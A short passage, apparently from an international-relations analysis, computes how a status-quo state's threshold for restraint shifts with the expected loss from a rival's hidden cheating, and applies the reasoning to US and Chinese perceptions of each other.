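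If the status-quo state expected to lose only 20 from its rival's hidden cheating instead of 100, a 10 percent chance of cheating would leave restraint worth 9 − 2 = 7, and the state's threshold would be about 0.89 rather than 0.96. Here the label affects compliance, but only through each government's perception of its rival's type. Washington would probably put the loss from Chinese cheating near the top of the scale. Beijing would do the same for American cheating, and is unlikely to lower its estimate because of a study of which country is really revisionist.
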